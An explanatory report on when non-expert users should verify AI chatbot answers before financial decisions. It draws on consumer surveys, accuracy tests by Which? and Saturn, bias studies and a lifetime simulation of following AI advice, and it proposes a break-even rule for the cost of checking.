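# When a Non-Expert Should Have an AI Answer Checked Before a Financial Decision

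## What a human check is and when it is worth its cost

People with no financial training now ask AI chatbots how to save, borrow, insure themselves and pay tax. They then have to decide whether to act on the answer or first spend time, and perhaps money, checking it. David Kendrick, a 53-year-old IT manager in Dayton, Ohio, faced this choice after a pay rise. He asked ChatGPT whether to use the extra income to pay off debt faster or put it into his Roth IRA, an American retirement account that savers fund from taxed income. ChatGPT suggested the Roth, and he followed the suggestion. His story appears in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, a 2026 report by the US broadcaster NPR. If the suggestion was wrong for him, he would pay extra interest on the debt, spread over years and easy to overlook.

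In a human check, a person compares an AI's output with an independent source, or someone else reviews it, before anyone acts on it. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces fluent answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots that answer questions on any subject, and no regulator has authorised them as financial advisers. Kendrick is a non-expert user, a person making a decision about their own money without professional training in the matter. When ChatGPT starts praising all his ideas, he tells it to stop. This is sensible, but it isn't a human check because the next answer comes from the same system. His yearly meeting with a human adviser would count if he raised the Roth question there before moving any money.

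### How many people use AI for money decisions

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial decisions depend heavily on the question asked. In April 2026, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK consumers for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator. According to the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 16% were using AI for at least one personal finance task. Of those users, 61% asked it to suggest what they should do, so roughly one UK consumer in ten, like Kendrick, asks AI for suggestions about personal finance.

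In the United States, the polling company Gallup found that 18% of adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*). About three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so around 14% of all adults had used AI for it. *The Money Prompt* (November 2026), a study by the research arm of the payments news site PYMNTS, found a higher US figure. On average across its surveys from May to September 2026, 24% of consumers had used generative AI for money management in the previous 12 months.

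Broader questions produce much larger numbers. Lloyds Banking Group reported that 56% of UK adults had used AI for money matters in the past year, according to TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* (2025), but that includes anyone who had used it to look for information about money. Survey results also differ on whether people short of money use AI more. Among people seeking guidance, Gallup found slightly higher use by the financially stressed (21%) than by those it classes as financially fulfilled (15%). In the PYMNTS surveys, use was lower among people struggling to pay their bills (20%) than among those not living from one pay cheque to the next (27%). This matters because the same error does more harm to a household with no savings.

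### Four kinds of check

The cheapest check is to look up an official source. Kendrick could have found the annual limit on Roth contributions on the US tax authority's website in a few minutes, for free. In the UK, a saver can compare a chatbot's claim about the State Pension with the forecast on the government's site. Lookups like these work well for figures, deadlines and eligibility rules, but badly for judgements such as whether a particular person should put money into a retirement account or pay down a particular loan, which no official page covers. General web searching is a looser version of this check, and Gallup found that 73% of people in the US who sought guidance had done their own internet research. But a page found through a search may be no more reliable than the chatbot, and may be among the texts that shaped its answer.

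Asking family or friends is also usually free. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) groups them with online research as low-cost sources and contrasts both with professionals, who cost more. According to Kemp, 43% of financially stressed guidance-seekers in the US had asked family and 14% had used a professional adviser, compared with 19% and 60% of the financially fulfilled. So the people with the least room for a mistake tend to rely on relatives, who may know no more than they do.

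Some trained help is also free, within limits. Pension Wise (2026), a UK government service, explains the ways of taking money out of a pension, either in an instant online appointment or in a booked one with a specialist. According to an earlier Pension Wise leaflet, a conversation with a specialist took 45 to 60 minutes and was open only to people aged 50 or over with a defined contribution pension, in which the saver builds up a pot of invested money. The specialists can correct a chatbot's misstatement of the pension rules, but they will not recommend products or tell anyone how to invest, so a user who wants its choice of fund checked will have to ask elsewhere.

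A paid professional can give that opinion. *How much financial advice costs*, Thomas's guide for the consumer group Which?, reports that UK advisers charged an average of £205 an hour in 2026, a figure from the adviser comparison site VouchedFor. Some investment platforms sell one-off sessions for about £500 to £1,000, though in most cases those advisers can recommend only the platform's own products. A financial plan involving £100,000 of investments costs £2,326 upfront. Getting advice also takes time, since Thomas suggests getting three quotes, and the free first meeting that many advisers offer ends before they make any firm recommendation.

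Small savers can have trouble finding an adviser as well as paying for one. The fund manager Schroders surveyed 400 advisers in 2025 and found that only 25% of independent advisers would work with clients who had less than £50,000 to invest, down from 53% in 2019. For someone with £3,000 to invest, an hour at the average rate would cost about 7% of the money.

The remaining kind of check is an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before an AI agent carries it out. Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as buying or transferring money, as well as giving answers. For example, Yonder described to its respondents an AI that moves money between accounts to keep the user out of overdraft, but only with permission each time. Across five such products, 30% of people said they would probably or definitely use a version that asks permission, against 20% for one that acts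 alone within rules they had set. Confirming takes seconds and costs no money, and the delay lasts only until the user looks at the screen. However, the prompt shows what the agent proposes but may not show anything to compare it with, so a user who approves without looking at a balance, a bill or a rival price has not checked the proposal.

### Doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it

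A check helps only if people use it successfully. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to wrong AI answers while trying to get something done. It distinguishes between skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with one or more other sources, and it can be attempted without success, since a person can check and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision.

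Skepticism, verification and reliance can occur in any combination. A person may suspect an answer and follow it anyway, or reject a correct one without checking it. Researchers have mostly measured reliance. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies and classify all 18 as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. People may follow bad advice because they never doubted it, doubted it but did nothing, or checked it and found no problem. Each of these failures needs a different remedy, but studies of reliance often cannot show which one occurred.

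Non-experts in particular may doubt an AI's answer without knowing how to check it. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, told an AI model that her husband was joining her firm and asked how they should structure the business. According to Michigan Public, the model confidently recommended an S corporation, a type of business with some tax advantages. After she kept questioning it and adding information, it recommended an LLC instead. Harrison credits her background knowledge for the catch. She knew which facts the first answer had ignored. A shop owner with no training might have felt just as uneasy about that answer without knowing what to add or look up.

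Omissions are even harder to catch. If a chatbot misquotes a tax allowance, a user can find the right figure on an official page, but they have nothing to look up if it leaves out an allowance they have never heard of. Links to sources help with misquotes because they make it easier to try to check the answer. An explanation without links may discourage checking, since Blanchard and colleagues suggest that it can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

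In a Yonder survey of people who had used AI while shopping for financial products, most said they had compared its advice with information from a provider or another source, from 62% for credit cards to 80% for home insurance. Far fewer said they had spoken to a real person at a financial organisation (13% to 21%) or consulted friends and family (8% to 23%). These figures are self-reported, and nobody tested whether the comparisons would have exposed an error. It is also unclear what most respondents finally did, since only 14% to 25% said they had followed the AI's suggestion and 2% to 6% said they had ignored it.

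Other surveys suggest heavier reliance. Among Canadians who use AI tools, 41% use them for financial advice and 73% of that group act on it, according to the data analytics company JD Power (2026). Yet no more than three in ten Canadian adults told Gallup that they had even some confidence in AI's financial expertise. The two surveys cover different groups, and people who use AI for money presumably trust it more than those who don't, so the figures don't prove that the same people distrust the advice and follow it anyway. They do make stated distrust a poor guide to behaviour. Four in ten Americans who use AI for money management told PYMNTS that it had fully or mostly replaced their previous method, so some of them no longer routinely use the source they might have compared its answers with.

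### The break-even rule

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on six quantities:

- p is the chance that the AI's answer is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to make the decision a bad one.
- L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer.
- d is the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that the check catches and corrects.
- C is the cost of the check, including fees, the user's time and any cost of delay.
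- f is the chance that the check overturns an answer that was correct.
- M is the loss from abandoning a correct answer.

Suppose first that the user acts without checking. The expected loss is the chance of a wrong answer multiplied by the damage:

p × L

With a check, the user pays C whatever happens. Some wrong answers still get through, a share 1 − d of them, and the check also spoils some correct ones. The expected loss becomes:

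C + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × M

The check pays when the second total is smaller than the first. Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides leaves:

p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × M

The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is the check's total cost. Dividing the right side by p × d gives the break-even loss. The check is worth having when L is above that amount.

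Suppose an AI's answer has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong (p = 0.1), and a check that catches half of all errors (d = 0.5) costs £20, perhaps an hour's reading for someone who values their time at £20 an hour. If the check never overturns a correct answer (f = 0), the break-even loss is £20 ÷ 0.05, or £400. Now suppose the check leads the user to reject one in twenty correct answers (f = 0.05), losing £200 each time. This could easily happen if the checker is a relative with out-of-date knowledge. It adds an expected 0.9 × 0.05 × £200 = £9 to the cost of the check, which raises the break-even loss to £29 ÷ 0.05, or £580. These inputs are all illustrative. Tests of chatbots and experiments with users give better values for p and d, and both vary a good deal with the question and the person.

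Doubt, verification and reliance each affect a different part of the formula. Well-founded doubt about an answer raises p for that answer. If something about it makes an error twice as likely, the £400 threshold falls to £200. Attempting verification costs C, and d measures how often the attempt succeeds. The user suffers the loss L only if they rely on the answer. A non-expert who doubts the answer but cannot verify it has a high p and a very low d, so even a free check may be worth little to them. With d at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same £20 of effort makes sense only when £4,000 or more is at stake.

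A second check is worth less than the first. In the £400 example, if the first check finds nothing wrong, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 10% to about 5.3%. A further check with the same cost and detection rate is then worth its cost only if the potential loss is at least £760. This assumes the second check can catch what the first one missed, which a second web page can't do if it repeats the first page's mistake.

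The cost of a check, C, includes the cost of delay, which depends on the decision. Moving £10,000 from an account paying 1% to one paying 4% earns about £6 more a week, so waiting a week for a second opinion costs about £6. If a tax deadline passes or a fixed-rate offer expires during that week, the delay can cost far more than the adviser.

L covers only what the user cannot get back, so a purchase with a full refund period has a small L even when the price is high. The rule also counts every pound equally, which suits a household with savings better than one that would miss rent after losing £300. The second household has reason to check even below the break-even point. Finally, L depends on recourse, a formal way to complain or claim compensation, and many users have false beliefs about it. When the FCA survey asked what people could do if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot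 went wrong, only 40% correctly answered that no formal route exists. Among those already using AI for personal finance, 41% picked at least one route that does not apply, such as the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK consumers and financial firms. Someone who wrongly expects compensation sets L too low and skips checks that are worth their cost.

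## How often chatbots get money questions wrong

Several organisations have tested chatbots on money questions, but none of the tests directly measures p, the chance that an answer is materially wrong. In September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" The figure was deliberately wrong, as the allowance was £20,000. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice on investing the full £25,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and the last two also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

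The test had 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights. Experts at Which? marked every answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and the combined scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. These scores were a poor guide to performance on the ISA question, where Copilot, which scored 68% overall, missed the mistake that Meta AI caught.

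An answer can also cost the user money even if nothing in it is false. When Which? asked about tax codes and refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to both the free government service and refund companies known for high fees.

### What happens to a saver who pays in too much

An Individual Savings Account (ISA) is a UK account for savings and investments. Savers pay no tax on the interest, income or capital gains they earn in it. The government's guide *Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs)* lists four types: cash, stocks and shares, innovative finance (which includes peer-to-peer loans) and the Lifetime ISA. The £20,000 limit applies to the total a person pays into their ISAs in one tax year (6 April to 5 April).

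The rule will soon be harder to state correctly. From April 2027, people under 65 will be able to pay only £12,000 a year into cash ISAs, though the overall ISA limit will stay at £20,000, according to an updated guide from Which? (2018). After that change, a chatbot that still tells a 40-year-old to put £20,000 into a cash ISA will be wrong.

An ISA provider would probably stop a saver from paying £25,000 into its ISAs, because HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, requires each provider's systems to prevent customers from exceeding the limit. But HMRC says in its guidance for providers, *How to manage ISA subscriptions*, that they need not find out what a customer has paid in elsewhere. Someone who splits the money between two providers is responsible for staying within the limit.

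If that saver goes over the limit, the remedy depends on when the provider finds out. Under the HMRC guidance *How to close, void or repair an ISA*, a provider that learns of the excess in the same tax year can remove it and any gains on it. If the excess is from an earlier year, the provider has to wait for a notice from HMRC, which may write to the saver first. In both cases the saver loses the tax relief on the excess, and the rest of the account stays tax-free. Lu (2024) asked on HMRC's online forum about a provider that had put £5,000 into an ISA on top of a full £20,000. HMRC replied that the excess would get no ISA relief and that any interest or gain on it would be taxable.

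ChatGPT and Copilot made a plain factual error here, but it would have cost most savers less than a financial adviser charges for an hour. At 4% interest, £5,000 earns £200 in a year, and someone who pays tax at 20% would owe at most £40 of it. They would owe nothing if the £200 fell within their personal savings allowance, the amount of interest people can receive untaxed outside an ISA. The bill could be larger if the money went into shares that rose sharply.

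### The Saturn study

A much larger test, *Artificial Authority* (2026) by the UK technology company Saturn, put 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt, savings and similar matters to 18 AI models. Saturn asked each model every question five times, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. That makes 10,890 answers if every run produced one.

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) is the fullest public account of the results. Saturn left one retired model out of the headline figures. The other 17 failed to give an acceptable answer 57% of the time on average. They failed 46% of the easiest questions, which tested general financial literacy and needed no calculation, and 88% of the hard questions, where several tax rules interacted and the answer needed precise figures. Some models failed 99% of the hard questions,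 according to *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (Professional Adviser, 2026).

Free models failed 63% of the time on average, and paid ones 49%. The worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 82% of the time, and the best, ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max), failed 56%. The best model overall, the paid Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, failed 39% of all questions and 67% of the hard ones. Free models differed by as much as 26 percentage points, more than the 14-point gap between the free and paid averages, so a user who can't pay still gains a lot by choosing a better free model. This choice matters most to people with little money, who are the most likely to depend on free tools.

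The test also included versions of Gemini and Copilot and, according to Professional Adviser, Grok. Developers have released newer models since September 2026. Newer models generally beat older ones in Saturn's test, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. The best model available now therefore probably has a failure rate below 39%, but how far below won't be known until somebody repeats the test.

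### One missing item fails the answer

Saturn used all-pass scoring, meaning an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline the question required. An answer that made no errors but left out one required deadline got the same failing mark as one that invented a tax rule.

This kind of scoring produces high failure rates even when most of the content is right. Suppose a chatbot gets each required item right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The chance of a complete answer is then 43% for a question that requires eight items (0.9⁸) and 12% for one that requires 20 (0.9²⁰). These match Saturn's average and its result on hard questions. The item counts are made up, and real mistakes tend to cluster, since a model that misreads a question will miss several items at once. But part of the drop on hard questions may come from longer lists of required items, as well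 as from worse reasoning about each one.

Randall gives the share of failures that fell into four categories. Multiplying each share by 57% gives a rough share of all answers:

| Reason for failing | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way that no other category covers | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Leaves out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Contains an invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
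| Uses out-of-date rules | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other failures, which Randall does not break down | 36.1% | 20.6% |

About 32% of all answers failed because they left something out, which accounts for more than half of the failures. About 5% of all answers failed because they gave invented or out-of-date rules. Another fifth of all answers failed for other reasons, which could range from a serious miscalculation to something trivial.

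### Why 57% is not the chance of a bad decision

Saturn's 57% includes omissions that would make no difference to the person asking, which p in the break-even rule excludes. For example, an answer might give the correct ISA allowance but not mention that the tax year ends on 5 April. The omission wouldn't affect someone paying in during June, but someone who reads the answer on 4 April and plans to pay in at the end of the month would lose whatever is left of that year's allowance, because savers can't carry it forward. Saturn would fail the answer in both cases if the deadline was on its list.

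The 3.5% of answers that failed for invented rules would be a poor value for p as well. It leaves out omissions that do matter, out-of-date rules and any wrong calculations among the other failures. It also includes invented rules that would not have changed what the user did. For a £20 check that catches half of all errors, raising p from 3.5% to 57% lowers the break-even loss from about £1,140 to about £70. A value towards the lower end seems more reasonable for a simple factual question put to a good paid model. For a question about a large pension withdrawal that involves several tax rules, a much higher value would be safer.

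The potential loss varies even more than the chance of error. In one of Saturn's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated a pension tax rule, and a user who acted on the answer could have faced a £17,500 tax bill, according to 金融界. That is more than 400 times the £40 in the ISA example. In another test, a model gave a made-up rule that people can stop repaying student loans by moving abroad. A graduate who believed this might build up arrears for years before finding out.

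Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. Its *We exist to enable financial peace of mind* describes the company's business as giving financial advisers AI tools, and Randall reports that it serves more than 750 advice firms. Those firms gain if the public thinks general-purpose chatbots are unreliable. This doesn't mean Saturn marked answers unfairly, but it is a reason to look closely at the choices that raised the failure rate, mainly all-pass scoring. The strict standard is defensible, since a client who pays an adviser expects to hear about deadlines. However, Randall reports no score for human advisers on the same 121 questions, so it is unclear how many advisers would have passed.

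### A test that gave partial marks

A later test by Which? used a more lenient method. It put 15 common personal finance questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, and to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Its experts marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy, with separate marks for honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. Average accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini.

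These percentages measure something different from Saturn's. They allow partial credit, so a mostly correct answer with one gap might get 16 marks out of 20, while the same answer could fail outright under Saturn's scoring. An accuracy score of 58% therefore doesn't mean that 42% of answers were wrong. It also makes little sense to average the two sets of results, or to rank a tool by comparing its score in one with its score in the other.

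The tools did well on questions with a settled answer that many websites explain, such as how equity release works or how much the State Pension is worth, but badly on facts that change. When Which? asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that didn't exist and Copilot quoted inaccurate rates. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. A quick check of the provider's or the government's website would catch mistakes like these.

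Sometimes chatbots gave a wrong answer because the question left out a detail. Which? asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions but didn't say that the user lived in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. UK insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so a British traveller who relied on the answer might fail to declare an illness and later lose a claim. The answer would look reasonable to someone who didn't know that it described another country's insurance market.

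Google objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample. OpenAI said it got different results when it ran its own tests with ChatGPT's search tool switched on. Both are fair objections to treating the scores as error rates, since 75 answers are enough to show that mistakes happen but not how often. Josh Wilson, the data journalist who ran the test, concedes in an interview with Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that the results are a snapshot and that someone typing in the same questions won't get the same responses every time. But he argues that if even one user in 20 gets a harmful answer, the harm is large because so many people use these tools. Which? also has a commercial interest, though a less direct one than Saturn's, because it sells a £49-a-year subscription to its own money guidance.

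### When chatbots disagree

Different chatbots, or the same chatbot at different times, can also give different answers to the same question. Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) tested this by asking seven chatbots the same three questions and then changing only the race or gender of the person described. The study appeared in the Journal of Financial Planning in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

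*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), the university's own account, describes the three people. The first, a 30-year-old earning $100,000 with two children and a spouse who didn't work, asked how much to keep in emergency savings. The second, a 67-year-old retiree, asked how fast to draw down retirement savings. The third resembled the first but had $300,000 to invest and wanted to take little risk.

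All seven tools recommended that the retiree withdraw 4%, in line with traditional planning advice. Their recommendations for emergency savings differed, with Claude recommending $37,500, about $10,000 more than the average of the other tools. On the investment question, Gemini gave no amount and suggested seeing a professional. The researchers judged the advice sound overall but objected that it varied.

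Two recommendations can differ like this and both be reasonable. If the family spends $6,250 a month, $37,500 covers six months and $27,500 covers a little over four. Planners commonly suggest keeping three to six months' spending, so both amounts are defensible. A family that follows the higher recommendation gives up some investment return for more protection if the earner loses their job. The better choice depends on how secure the job is and how much the risk worries them.

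When a question has one correct answer, disagreement between chatbots is a good reason to look it up. If one chatbot puts the ISA allowance at £20,000 and another accepts £25,000, at least one of them is wrong. Laughlin suggests trying two or three tools for this sort of reason. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. A saver who put the £25,000 question to ChatGPT and then to Copilot would have got the same wrong answer from both. Even when several tools are right, as they may well be about the 4% withdrawal rate, they may all be repeating the same widely published rule, so seven matching answers are worth less than seven independent opinions.

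When the researchers varied race and gender, ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people in the same circumstances. Meta AI recommended portfolios with fewer stocks for women. Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers, suggests that the advice may reflect an assumption that a minority worker would take longer to find a new job. A user sees only their own answer, and checking it would not expose the pattern, because either size of fund might be sensible. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since chatbots' answers vary from run to run and Peat doesn't say how often the researchers repeated each question.

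*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) used a much larger set of cases, asking GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to choose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for each of the same 1,000 hypothetical investors. Researchers at King's College London, who studied investment advice to mainly wealthy clients, conclude that nobody should treat AI advice as one consistent product and that each model needs its own test. They also warn against assuming that a cautious portfolio is a suitable one. A portfolio with few stocks, for example, may be a poor choice for a 30-year-old saving for retirement.

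### Losses that people report

All of these tests measure the quality of answers, not what happened to people who acted on them. In an anecdotal account reported by 金融界, Sarah Coles, head of personal finance at the investment platform AJ Bell, said some advisers had heard from clients who received odd suggestions from AI and wanted to know whether they had done any damage.

In a 2025 Pearl.com survey of 2,000 US adults, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following financial advice from an AI chatbot, according to PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026). Pearl sells access to human experts, so it benefits from a high number. The losses are self-reported, and nobody checked whether they happened or whether the advice caused them. If a chatbot suggests a broad share fund and the market falls the next month, the user has lost money without receiving wrong advice. The survey also misses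 people who lost money without noticing.

If the 19% refers to all adults, it is hard to reconcile with the Gallup and PYMNTS surveys, in which roughly 14% and 24% used AI for money matters at all. Pearl's question may have covered a longer period or defined advice more loosely, but it would still be surprising if most users had lost more than $100. Pearl's survey also doesn't compare AI users with people who followed a relative's advice or their own hunches, some of whom must have lost $100 too.

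Even if the 19% figure is accurate, it can't be used as p, because it is a share of people and p is the chance per answer. For example, someone who acts on 20 chatbot answers, each with a 1% chance of costing them more than $100, has about an 18% chance of losing that much at least once.

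## Results of following AI advice compared with the alternatives

Marking a chatbot's answer against the correct one shows how far it falls short, but not whether the user would have done better without it. The main argument against requiring a human check is that many people would have taken no advice at all without the chatbot. Following an answer that Saturn would fail for a missing deadline may still be better than leaving the money where it is.

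Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI that the FCA's board commissioned. An FCA report on advice firms puts the number at about 4.6 million people and the typical client's assets at £250,000. Financial Planning Today's *16m people may not be getting the financial advice they need* reports an FCA estimate that 15.8 million adults probably needed advice in 2024 and did not get it. The estimate covers people with at least £10,000 in savings, investments or a pension they are about to use, so it leaves out poorer people who may need help with debts.

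People without an adviser can still get help with a decision. In the same FCA survey, 17% of people had used government-backed guidance such as MoneyHelper, about twice the 8.6% who had received regulated advice in the previous 12 months (Financial Planning Today, *3 in 5 savers holding too much cash says FCA*).

Making a check compulsory has a drawback that the break-even rule leaves out, because some people will give up and do nothing. Suppose that acting on unchecked AI advice leaves the average user £200 better off than doing nothing, even after counting the errors. If one answer in ten is wrong and a wrong answer costs £400, a free check that catches half of all errors saves the average user £20. If one user in ten gives up because of the requirement, the other nine save £180 between them and the tenth loses £200. The requirement then does slightly more harm than good, even though the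 check is free. These figures are illustrative, and they are not a reason to avoid checking voluntarily. The argument depends mostly on the £200 figure, and so on whether acting on AI advice is better than doing nothing.

### Simulating a lifetime of AI advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) give the fullest estimate of that gain in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 US adults to write their own prompts and kept the 952 responses that passed their quality checks. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend or save over the coming year and how to invest. The average description was 43 words long, and only about a third of descriptions mentioned a dollar amount. Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, gives a typical example: "Where should I invest starting with $50 and consistently adding $25 a month after?"

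The researchers then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and live to 89 at most. For each person and each year of life, they:

1. picked a random prompt by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status
2. replaced the figures in the prompt with the simulated person's own
3. sent the prompt to an AI model, which answered in 200 words or fewer
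4. had a second model turn the answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment
5. drew that year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random, based on US data, to set the starting point for the next year.

In one case, a 26-year-old earning $68,810 wanted to enjoy life more without saving less. The AI suggested an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. A second model converted this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, including $12,445 in diversified stock funds.

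Most of the results come from GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model when the researchers ran the analysis. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. The researchers compared the simulated lives with what respondents said they did, and with the best decisions under a standard economic model of lifetime saving. They also tested their own prompt, which gave the AI full figures and asked it to act as a professional adviser.

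The AI's advice looks good compared with what people actually do. A third of respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Among simulated people who followed the AI's advice every year, nearly all owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. They also held proportionally less in stocks after about age 45, as standard theory recommends.

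The AI's advice had a much smaller effect when the researchers applied it once to each respondent's current finances. The share of people owning stocks rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. The average proportion of wealth in stocks rose by about 5 points, compared with as much as 40 in the full simulation. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about a bonus should expect an effect closer to the smaller figure.

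### Failures after job loss and in rebalancing

The AI handled changes in circumstances badly. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by roughly half, and the AI told them to cut spending by a similar proportion even though they had sizeable savings. In the economic model, people draw on their savings and their spending barely falls. Real households also cut spending sharply when someone loses a job, so the AI's advice here matches what people already do.

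The AI's advice on rebalancing was worse than what people already do. Suppose an investor wants 60% of a $100,000 portfolio in stocks, and the stocks then rise by half. Stocks now make up 69% of the portfolio, and the investor would have to sell $12,000 of them to get back to 60%. The AI almost never recommended such sales. It told people where to put new savings and let the existing portfolio drift with the market. Choukhmane and colleagues cite an earlier study suggesting that real households undo about half of this drift.

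The AI was also too cautious with retirees' money. More than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were 4% or less of the person's assets. All seven chatbots in the three-question test gave the 67-year-old the same 4% rule of thumb. Almost nobody in the economic model withdraws so little. A retiree who sticks to 4% is unlikely to run out of money but may die with a large part of it unspent. As a possible defence, Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the AI may be setting high savings targets because people usually fall short of them.

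The researchers' more detailed prompt led to better advice after job loss and in retirement, but made almost no difference to advice on rebalancing. These weaknesses appear at times a user can recognise, such as after a job loss, a large market move or retirement. A second opinion is probably more useful then than for an ordinary question about how much to save.

### Who gets worse advice

The researchers also ran the simulation with prompts from one group at a time. Every run used the same sequence of pay, job losses and market returns, so the differences between runs come only from the prompts and the AI's answers to them.

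| Whose prompts | Compared with | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | People who got all five right | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Less in stocks |
| People who had not used AI for financial guidance in the past three months | People who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Less saving |
| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Less in stocks |

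Holding less in stocks lowers both risk and average wealth, so the first and third gaps are not pure losses. The gap by AI experience is harder to justify because it comes from advice to save less.

To find out why men and women got different advice, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. The recommended share of stocks was 1.5 percentage points lower for women's prompts with the female label than for men's prompts with the male label. About two-thirds of that difference came from what people wrote and one-third from the label alone. Vereckey applies this split to the gap in wealth, but the experiment measured only one year's recommendation. Race labels made almost no difference to the recommended share of stocks.

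A non-expert can't easily avoid these gaps, because writing a better prompt requires some of the knowledge they lack. As Taha Choukhmane told Vereckey, "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is." Still, a 4% gap at 60 is small compared with the difference between having savings and having almost none.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated people do exactly what the AI tells them every year for up to 68 years. Choukhmane and colleagues say they measured the effect of following the advice, as opposed to receiving it. The comparison is therefore lopsided, because it sets perfect obedience against what people actually do. A leaflet telling everyone to save 15% of their pay in a low-cost index fund would also produce very good results if everyone obeyed it from the age of 22. The study shows that GPT-5.2 usually gives sensible standard advice, but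 not how much richer a chatbot makes the people who use one.

Most of the factual errors described in the previous section would also do no damage in this simulation. The second model extracts only spending and investment amounts, and the simulation applies the correct tax rules itself. A pension rule invented by the AI would hurt the simulated person only if it changed those amounts. The simulation also omits insurance, housing and debt management, where one wrong answer can be expensive.

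Averages also leave out some variation in the advice. When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the recommended annual spending typically varied by about $3,200 and the recommended proportion in stocks by 6.5 percentage points (both median standard deviations).

Choukhmane and colleagues cite early evidence from a 2026 study of an AI-powered investment adviser whose customers acted on its recommendations. Customers who intervened more earned worse returns for the risk they took. They may also have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that non-experts can lose money by second-guessing good advice. In the break-even rule, this would raise f, the chance that a check overturns a correct answer.

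### When a few cues decide the advice

Advice can be good on average and still be badly wrong for one person, particularly if the AI ignores most of what that person has said. Ross and Lo (2026) call this failure to use client information "heuristic collapse" in *One Size Fits None*. They wrote 1,000 fictional client profiles that varied in age, income, savings, debt, dependants, investment timeline, willingness to take risk and other traits. They kept the traits almost uncorrelated so that they could separate the effect of each one. Four OpenAI models then built a portfolio for every client from the same 20 products.

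For each type of investment, Ross and Lo fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the AI's allocation from the client's traits. They then measured how much of the prediction came from each trait. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the traits' shares, which add up to 1, their concentration score is:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

The score is higher when fewer traits account for the prediction, and it would be 0.1 if ten traits mattered equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks, with the client's stated risk tolerance accounting for 88% of the prediction. In the newer GPT-5.4, risk tolerance accounted for 55%, which was lower but still too much. For stocks, requiring the models to search the web reduced the weight on risk tolerance in three of them but increased it in GPT-5.4 Mini.

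Ross and Lo object that risk tolerance measures only willingness to take risk. An adviser also has to consider whether the client can afford a loss, which depends on their savings, debts and how soon they need the money. A 60-year-old with large debts and a 30-year-old with none might both describe themselves as aggressive investors, and a model that relies mainly on that description would give them similar portfolios. Other researchers think it is broadly appropriate for advice to depend strongly on risk tolerance. Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for each client, but they argue that no single trait should determine so much of it.

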